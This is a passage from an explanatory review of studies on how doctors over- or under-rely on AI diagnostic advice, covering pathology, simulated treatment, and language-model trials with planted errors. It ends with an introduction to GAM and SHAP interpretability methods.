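Few of the experiments described so far put doctors under much time pressure, and hardly any let them find out whether the advice had been right. Real work differs on both counts. Time pressure might make clinicians rely more on a model, while seeing how patients fare should teach them when it is wrong. Two experiments published in 2026 tested these expectations, one with pathologists estimating tumour cells and the other with physicians treating fictional patients.

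### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with help from a real AI model. The model gave an estimate, showed its clearest examples of a tumour cell and a normal cell, and could mark the cells it had detected with coloured dots. It was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round,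 half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of it.

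### Where the 7% comes from

An estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 is rarely exactly right, so the researchers counted it as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. They counted a decision as automation bias when a participant's initial estimate was correct, the AI's was incorrect, and the participant's final estimate was incorrect after seeing the AI's. This happened in 38 of 560 decisions, or 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% that Goddard's review found in other fields.

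When participants followed the AI across the 25% cut-off, they moved from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times and from the correct side to the wrong side 38 times, a net loss of nine correct answers. Average error still fell, which is possible because many estimates moved closer to the true value without crossing the cut-off. With so few changes, the difference between 38 and 29 could also be chance.

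As in the earache experiment, the rate would be higher if it counted only the decisions where over-reliance was possible. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images and participants alone were correct on 80% of those. They would have had 112 opportunities to over-rely, and the 38 harmful changes would be a rate of 34%.

Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary inconsistency, which the study cannot measure because nobody repeated the task without AI. Without such a comparison, a study can overstate how much doctors defer to AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), for example, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in some, chosen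 at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where it was visible and in 39% where it was hidden. Most of the matches that look like deference would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

### Moving part of the way

The cut-off also says little about how far people moved. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has been given, even while adjusting it. To measure this, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that treats each final estimate as a weighted average:

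final estimate = (0.55 × own first estimate) + (0.44 × AI's estimate) + a constant

Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells. A pathologist who estimated 20% alone and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, if we ignore the constant. The researchers would count this as automation bias, although the pathologist never adopted the AI's answer. If another sample contained 60%, and the pathologist first estimated 60% and the AI 30%, the final estimate would be about 46%. This error is larger, but the researchers would not count it because the estimate is still above 25%.

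The weights are averages, so they would look much the same if every pathologist moved a little less than halfway toward the AI's number or if some copied it while others ignored it. A weight of 0.44 is also not necessarily too high, since averaging two independent opinions often gives a better answer than either.

The AI's true influence was probably smaller than 0.44. When someone's first guess is unusually poor, a second is often closer to the truth. Because the AI's estimate is also informative about the truth, second estimates would tend to move towards the AI's even if participants never looked at it.

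This problem also affects a result that looks like good judgement. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But when the AI was closer, the first estimate was often poor, and a second attempt would tend to improve it even without the AI. The 0.30 is better evidence of anchoring, because participants are less likely to drift by chance towards a number that is further from the truth.

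*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same task to study what happens when a person and an AI make similar mistakes. The AI's weight was 0.60 when its estimate was within 15 points of the person's mistaken first estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when the two estimates were further apart. The researchers see this as confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to advice that agrees with them. However, they kept the cases with similar estimates only if the final answer was also wrong in the same direction, but did not apply this rule to the other cases. The rule removed people who had overcorrected, which may have made the AI's weight look larger.

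### What the countdown changed

Participants made 19 harmful changes in 280 decisions with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. Time pressure did not make automation bias more common, though a study with so few cases could have missed a modest effect.

The countdown made participants rely more on the AI's number. The weight they gave it rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This may have been sensible, because the countdown made participants less accurate when they worked alone but did not affect the AI.

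Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. In the 19 harmful changes with the countdown, the final estimate was off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. They suggest that heavier reliance on the AI was the reason. But if the AI's estimate is 20 points from the participant's own, raising its weight by 0.07 moves the final answer by only 1.4 points, far less than the 8.4-point difference. The errors also varied so much within each group that the difference could easily be due to chance.

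Time pressure can also make clinicians less likely to use advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians listened to reports on injured children and decided, within a time limit, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In one version, a simulated AI summarised the information as it came in and gave a recommendation at the end. With this version, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

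In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, however, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Those who waited seldom changed their minds:

- Participants had the wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared in 66 decisions, and switched to the right answer in 15 of them (23%).
- They had the right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared in 31 decisions, and switched to the wrong answer in two of them (6%).

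These counts are more trustworthy than comparisons between sessions weeks apart, because the researchers could see people change an answer just after the advice appeared. The counts suggest that under-reliance was the bigger problem.

Time pressure may have had different effects in the two studies because the pathologists could see the AI's estimate as soon as the image appeared, while the trauma clinicians had often decided before the AI gave its recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with people who were not experts in the task. When the AI's prediction came first, people with less time stayed closer to it, even if it was wrong. When the prediction came after their own decision, people with less time were less likely to change their minds. In both cases, people with less time seemed to stick more closely to whichever judgment came first.

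### Experience and confidence

More experienced pathologists appeared to rely less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0 (no change from the first estimate) to 1 (full adoption of the AI's number). The score fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands, so someone with more than 15 years of experience would score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five. Only two participants were in the lowest band.

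However, the score ignores direction, so a participant who moves away from the AI's number also receives a positive score. Experienced pathologists may give more consistent answers, which would lower their scores even if the AI influenced them as much as it influenced others. Other research is also divided. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found ten studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of advice. Experts followed the advice less in five and showed no clear difference in the other five.

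Participants who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was barely statistically significant. Those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 for each point on a five-point scale. Rosbach and colleagues say that confidence when working with AI may increase dependence on it. It is at least as likely that dependence increased confidence, because participants rated their confidence after answering, and ending up close to the AI's number may have reassured them.

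Low reliance is useful only if it is selective. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies with and without AI, in random order. They recognised 88.8% of invasive cancers with AI and 82.7% without it. In 19 readings, both the AI and the pathologist using it missed a cancer, but the pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI in only five of those. The AI had marked all of these wrong predictions as low-confidence. Two less experienced pathologists still accepted answers that were badly wrong, such as normal tissue or a low-grade abnormality, while two specialists diagnosed a high-grade abnormality, which is a less dangerous mistake. These five cases illustrate how experience might help, but they are too few to measure its effect.

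### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

The pathologists never learned the true percentages, so they had no chance to find out when the AI was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that chance in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They used an online survey platform to recruit people who said they were doctors, and analysed the answers of 105, who had 13 years of experience on average.

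Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The instructions said that the drug's effectiveness was unproven but did not explain how the AI worked or how accurate it was.

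In fact, the labels meant nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The benefit of the drug is the difference between the two:

70 − 20 = 50

*When Success Is Not Enough* explains that psychologists call this difference the contingency between a cause and an outcome. Recoveries among treated patients are not enough to calculate it, because some of those patients would have recovered anyway.

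After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The correct answer was 50 for both groups. In a second experiment with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was 0.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | True effect |
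|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highly sensitive | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: lowly sensitive | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: highly sensitive | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: lowly sensitive | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and thought it worked better for them. In the first experiment, physicians overrated the drug for these patients, while their average rating for the other group was almost exactly right.

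The ratings for those patients hardly changed between the experiments, although the drug's true effect fell from 50 to 0. Both ratings were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. The wording of the question may have contributed to this, since physicians could take "effective" to mean that patients usually got better after taking the drug.

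### How treatment choices can make a wrong label look right

Vinas and colleagues suggest that the label biases the evidence that physicians collect. It influences whom they treat, and whom they treat determines what they can learn. The published averages show what a typical physician in the first experiment would have seen:

| Label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | All recoveries |
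|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 |
| Lowly sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 |

The physician could learn little about how "highly sensitive" patients fared without the drug, because only about three of them went untreated. The group had five more recoveries in total, but only because the physician treated more of its patients, so the higher total does not confirm the label. Checking the label requires comparing treated patients in the two groups, and 70% of them recovered in each group.

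In line with this explanation, physicians who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients rated it as more effective for that group. The correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. This does not prove that treating more patients changed their opinion, because physicians who already thought the drug worked would have used it more.

An earlier pair of experiments provides a better test. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, gave a similar task to 99 internet users and 170 psychology students. They told participants, at random, that their budget for the drug was either tight or ample, although everyone could afford to treat all 60 patients. Participants told that their budget was tight gave the drug to fewer patients in the less sensitive group and rated it as less effective for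 that group. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the difference in ratings to the difference in treatment. Because the budget descriptions were assigned at random, prior belief in the drug is an unlikely explanation.

The same study also shows that the label affected participants' judgement directly, as well as through the loop. When the drug worked, participants with an ample budget treated the two groups about equally often, yet still rated it as more effective for the supposedly sensitive patients.

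Lack of evidence explains even less in the physicians' second experiment. A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover, which was enough to raise serious doubts about the drug, whatever the physician thought of the labels.

### How much of this was a mistake?

It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at the start, because they knew nothing else about the patients or the disease and had no reason to doubt the AI. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The treatment percentages cover all 60 patients, so they include decisions made before the physicians had any evidence against the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference.

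Physicians also had fairly weak evidence against the labels. A typical physician in the first experiment could compare about 27 treated patients in one group with 17 in the other. With so few patients, the difference between two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 points. Physicians rated the drug 18.5 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group, and the results they saw could not have ruled out a real difference of that size. A physician who initially trusted the labels could therefore reasonably have kept some of that trust.

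The small number of patients does not explain the physicians' ratings in the second experiment. Comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones gives a margin of error of about 23 points around a true effect of zero, but the average ratings were 47 and 68. People often believe that an ineffective treatment works when most patients recover anyway, so this error can occur without AI. The 2025 participants also followed the labels, although nobody told them that the labels came from an AI. Neither study included patients without labels or a group whose labels were accurate, so we cannot say how much an AI's authority added.

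The physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 outcomes. Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more closely, nor did those with a better opinion of AI in general. Opinions of AI predicted behaviour similarly poorly among the radiologists in Gaube's chest X-ray study.

Learning from outcomes could be easier in a clinic, where doctors know more about each patient and can look for other reasons to doubt a classification. It could also be harder, because they usually wait weeks or months for a result, may never hear about patients they did not treat, and may lose some of their own skill after long use of a system. A hospital that reviewed only its overall recovery rates could, like the physicians, mistake a label's effect on treatment for proof that the label was right. To check the classification, it would need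 to compare patients who received the same treatment under different labels, and to know how similar patients in each group fared without that treatment.

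## Language models: physicians given fluent wrong diagnoses

Most of the systems described so far gave doctors a label, a number or a patch of colour. A large language model can also write an argument for its diagnosis, which may read just as well when the diagnosis is wrong. In an early trial, though, the more obvious problem was that physicians gained little from a model that outperformed them.

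Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians at the end of 2023. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, alongside their usual reference tools, and the other half had only those tools. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases, which were based on real patients and had never been publicly released. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

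Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median of 92% and scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The 16-point estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2 to 30 points) because it is based on three runs through six cases. The marking scheme may also have favored a chatbot. It gave only two points for the final diagnosis and many more for lists of findings and next steps, which a language model produces easily.

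All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, but its answers depended on what they typed. Some may have ignored a good answer, and others may never have received one. Goh and colleagues suggested training clinicians to write better prompts.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how the physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes.

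Everyone could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources, and nobody had to. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the recommendations unaltered and 22 to see a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but recognisable to a trained doctor. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives these results:

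| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences are averages over all six cases, and both are far larger than chance would explain. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was twice as large, or about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in the score for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest never read its advice, so the loss was presumably even larger among those who did.

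The registered marking scheme gave 18 points for the best diagnosis, nine for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one. A physician could therefore score 50% without naming the right disease, so these scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. The scheme also gave the final diagnosis much more weight than Goh's scheme did, which is one reason not to compare scores between the two trials.

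As in Dratsch's mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. On the assumption above, physicians given flawed advice scored roughly 60% on the flawed cases. If they would also have scored 60% on those cases without AI, the errors only deprived them of help. If they would have scored 80%, most of the loss came from over-reliance. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course, so the trial shows that bad advice can still mislead people after that training, but not whether the training helps.

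Sánchez calls it plausible that assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Qazi's trial did not test the effect of fluency either, since no group received the same wrong diagnoses in terse or awkward text.

### A traffic light for advice

The Lahore team then tried to make physicians more suspicious when suspicion was warranted, using a behavioural nudge, which changes how people see a choice but leaves all their options open. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups saw deliberate errors in three of the cases, but only one group received the nudge.

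The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel displayed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation was a coloured signal with a numerical rating. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registration, explains how the software chose the colour. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings:

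- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% turn the light red because they average 85%. Ratings of 100%, 98% and 96% average 98%, but the light is still only orange.

According to the preprint's abstract, physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the physicians and the model were different. We cannot tell which part of the nudge helped.

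Errors were probably easier for the signal to detect in this study than they would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors, so a model rating an altered recommendation could often detect that it did not fit the case. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, other models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and rate the recommendation highly. One of the three raters was also the model whose advice was being rated.

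Physicians who became more suspicious of every recommendation would also have scored better in this experiment, because half of the recommendations contained errors. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion might make physicians lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by catching bad advice. The average score for six cases cannot rule out a general rise in suspicion. A trial would need to show that the nudge lowered agreement with flawed recommendations without changing agreement with sound ones.

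### Three ways of presenting a diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used GPT-4's own mistakes and varied how it presented its answer. They gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

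The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One worked without a language model. Another saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. A third saw a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification. The fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis, a format called chain-of-thought. In the table of results, "followed" means that the radiologist gave GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one on its list. Where the table shows a range, one figure is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and the other is for cases in which it was not.

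| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 was right | Gain over no support | Followed GPT-4 when right | Followed GPT-4 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists recognise its errors, but the figures do not support this conclusion well. If correct, it would be an important exception to the discouraging results with heatmaps and feature lists.

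Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often as those who also saw the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning itself did not protect them. The results for the ranked list stood out from both.

The radiologists also don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps, they should have been warier when the steps were wrong. In this format, every wrong diagnosis also came with wrong reasoning, so they never saw a sound argument that contradicted the conclusion and revealed the error.

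Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the ranked list did so badly because five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This fits older research on how people judge lists of possible causes. But the cases GPT-4 got wrong also differed between formats. Its first choice in the ranked lists was wrong on seven cases, its single diagnosis on five, and its step-by-step answer on four. In some of the seven, the wrong diagnosis may also have been the obvious one, which many radiologists would have given unaided. Four to seven cases are also very few for judging how people respond to errors.

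### Better answers or better explanations?

Asking GPT-4 for a different format changed its answers as well as its explanations. This is a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could produce the result by itself. To see how much it might explain, imagine radiologists who copy GPT-4's diagnosis every time. Their score would equal GPT-4's accuracy:

- Copying from the step-by-step answers instead of the ranked lists would raise the score by 80 − 65 = 15 points. The real difference between those groups was 9.7 points.
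- Copying from the step-by-step answers instead of the single diagnoses would raise it by 80 − 75 = 5 points. The real difference was 7.2 points.

Copying the diagnoses without reading the reasoning could therefore explain all of the first difference and most of the second. GPT-4's accuracy may also have varied partly by chance, since one case out of 20 changes it by five percentage points.

The researchers knew about the problem and repeated the comparison using only cases where all three formats gave equally correct diagnoses and explanations. The radiologists' accuracy was then 77.6% without support, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had lost its advantage over the ranked list, which was now marginally ahead.

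This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against showing reasoning. The percentages and group sizes are consistent with it covering eight of the 20 cases. Radiologists in all three supported groups were right so often that GPT-4 was almost certainly right on all eight. The comparison therefore shows that the format hardly mattered when the advice was correct, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps when the advice is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues also note that it excludes the cases where support could make the most difference.

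The researchers also analyzed all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After adjustment, the odds of a correct answer with reasoning were about 1.7 times those with a single diagnosis and 2.8 times those with a ranked list. This is the best evidence in the study that the format itself matters. But the analysis still compares answers to different cases, and it cannot fully account for some of GPT-4's mistakes being easier to spot than others.

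A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnoses in advance, including some wrong ones, and have the model write each kind of explanation for every diagnosis. The source of the benefit may matter less to a hospital choosing how to set up a language model. If asking the model for its reasoning produces better diagnoses, that is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't mean doctors will catch the remaining errors, particularly since the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

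Timing may matter as well as format. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred most strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before making up their own minds.

### An assistant that listens in

A written case supplies the relevant facts, but a doctor in a consultation has to find them by asking, and a bad suggestion could lead to the wrong questions. The Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, in which family doctors talked to computer-generated patients, is closer to a real consultation. An AI assistant transcribed the conversation live and displayed a changing list of diagnoses with short reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider.

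Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant visible and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. The accuracy of their first diagnosis rose less, from 47.8% to 57.0%, and this gain was not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may come from the scoring, because doctors could add the assistant's suggestion as a second or third diagnosis without being penalized if it was wrong. The doctors without the assistant also had no reference tools, which put them at a disadvantage compared with doctors in an ordinary clinic. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, was one of the institutions behind the study.

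Seeing a wrong suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by 17 percentage points, and seeing a right one raised agreement by 18. The doctor's first diagnosis matched a right suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations where it was visible (82%) and 47 of 73 where it was hidden (64%). The earache and prescribing experiments showed the same pattern. The suggestions helped doctors on balance because the assistant was right in 62% of consultations.

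The assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of consultations and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. Some difference would make sense, because a doctor who already knows the answer has little to gain from the assistant and could be misled by it. But the researchers defined difficulty by how well doctors did without the assistant, and each patient case had only about three of those consultations, which tends to exaggerate the difference. A case could count as easy because three doctors happened to get it right, and other doctors would then tend to do worse on it, with or without AI. Similarly, a case could count as hard because those doctors happened to get it wrong, which would make the assistant look more helpful than it was.

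Consultations took 11% longer with the assistant, and doctors rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5.

### Did specialists copy the chatbot?

The largest of these trials took place with real patients in two Chinese hospitals. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist, then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. The patients saw 111 specialists in 24 fields.

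Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when PreA was used alone beforehand, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Such a brief look before a short appointment seems likely to encourage deference. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

To check whether specialists had copied from the PreA reports, the researchers tested whether a computer program could distinguish notes by specialists who had seen a report from notes by those who had not. The program did little better than guessing. The two groups' notes also did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

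This is good evidence that specialists weren't pasting in long passages of machine-written text, but much weaker evidence about over-reliance. If PreA usually suggested what a specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike whether the specialist thought independently or copied. If PreA was wrong about one patient in 20 and the specialist followed it in half of those cases, only one note in 40 would contain a resulting error, and a program comparing whole sets of notes would probably miss it.

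In a separate check, PreA's diagnosis substantially agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases. The two disagreed outright on history, diagnosis or tests in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. When specialists had filled in the part being compared, they agreed with PreA more than 90% of the time. PreA may have been accurate, specialists may have deferred to it, or both. A future trial could separate these explanations by having every patient use PreA and hiding a random half of the reports from the specialists, as the Spanish study did with its suggestions.

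### When the model is the better diagnostician

All these experiments used models that are now old or small. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in Science for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several simulated doctors. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, compares the system to a panel of clinical experts. The simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which questions or tests are worth the cost. The system receives information in stages, as a doctor would, instead of reading a finished summary.

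Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), in the Korean report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% right.

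With a gap this wide, ignoring the AI becomes much more costly than believing it. If the mistakes of the AI and the physicians are unrelated, the figures imply the following:

| | Hard published cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 53% | 42% |
| Only the physician is right | 6% | 9% |

In the hard cases, a physician would have about nine chances to gain from the AI's advice for every chance to lose by it. If the physician switched answers as often as participants in the earache experiment, who took good advice 51% of the time and bad advice 54% of the time, accuracy would rise from 36% to about 60%. That large improvement would still leave the physician 23 points below the AI alone, because the physician would reject good advice. In Goh's study, there was a similar gap between what the model could do and what physicians achieved with it.

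Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also described algorithm aversion, the tendency to overrule a program even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

The case for simply deferring to the AI is weaker than the table suggests. Park reports TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas in real hospitals specialists or teams handle such difficult cases. A specialist would be right more often when the AI was wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was also a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients. In a ward, patients forget things and give misleading answers, and a doctor can see that someone looks ill.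 Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

Physicians may also become worse judges of the advice as they use it more. Medical Economics cites evidence that endoscopists lost some skill after working with AI. This would make over-reliance harder to measure, because it counts only cases where the user could have done better without the model. As doctors lose the ability to diagnose a disease unaided, fewer of the AI's mistakes will count, and the measured rate of over-reliance could fall while patients receive just as many wrong diagnoses.

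## Data scientists reading SHAP and GAM plots

Before a doctor sees a model's advice, someone else has decided that the model is fit to use. Data scientists build and check models, and they can look through thousands of predictions and the data behind them. Two widely used interpretability tools are supposed to help them find faults. Generalized additive models (GAMs) are simple enough for people to read directly, while SHAP explains models that are not.

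### How a GAM makes a prediction

A GAM has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + ...

Each f is a curve that the model has learned from the data, and it can have almost any shape. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the guide to a free GAM tool from Microsoft, compares each curve to a lookup table. The software looks up one number per input, adds the numbers together and converts the total into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question the total is usually in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and the conversion is:

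probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The baseline is −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 18%. For a 45-year-old graduate who works 50 hours a week, the curves give 0.6 for age, 1.0 for education and 0.4 for hours:

−1.5 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.5

A score of 0.5 at age 45 means a 62% chance of a high income. If the age curve is 0.9 lower at 25 than at 45, a 25-year-old with the same education and hours scores −0.4, or 40%. The contributions of education and hours don't change, so the three plots show the whole model. However, a basic GAM cannot capture a degree adding more to the score at 45 than at 25. InterpretML can add terms for pairs of inputs, shown as heatmaps.

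### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Many models have no separate curves to plot. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP as a way to explain such a model one prediction at a time. The formula looks much like a GAM's:

prediction = average prediction + SHAP value for age + SHAP value for education + ...

SHAP values are specific to one person. The method starts with the average prediction, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the person. It then reveals the inputs one by one and records how far each moves the guess. The order usually affects these amounts, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

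Take a model with two inputs that gives these chances of a high income, and suppose that all four kinds of people are equally common:

| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 | 10% | 20% |
| Age 45 | 30% | 80% |

The average is 35%, and a 45-year-old graduate gets 80%. Revealing the age first moves the guess from 35% to 55%, and the degree then moves it to 80%. Revealing the degree first moves it from 35% to 50%, and the age then moves it to 80%. The SHAP values are the averages of these steps:

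age: (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25 points

degree: (25 + 15) ÷ 2 = 20 points

They add up, since 35 + 25 + 20 = 80. SHAP plots for this kind of model are often in log-odds, which makes them harder to read. With 14 inputs, an exact calculation needs 16,384 combinations, so software uses approximations or shortcuts.

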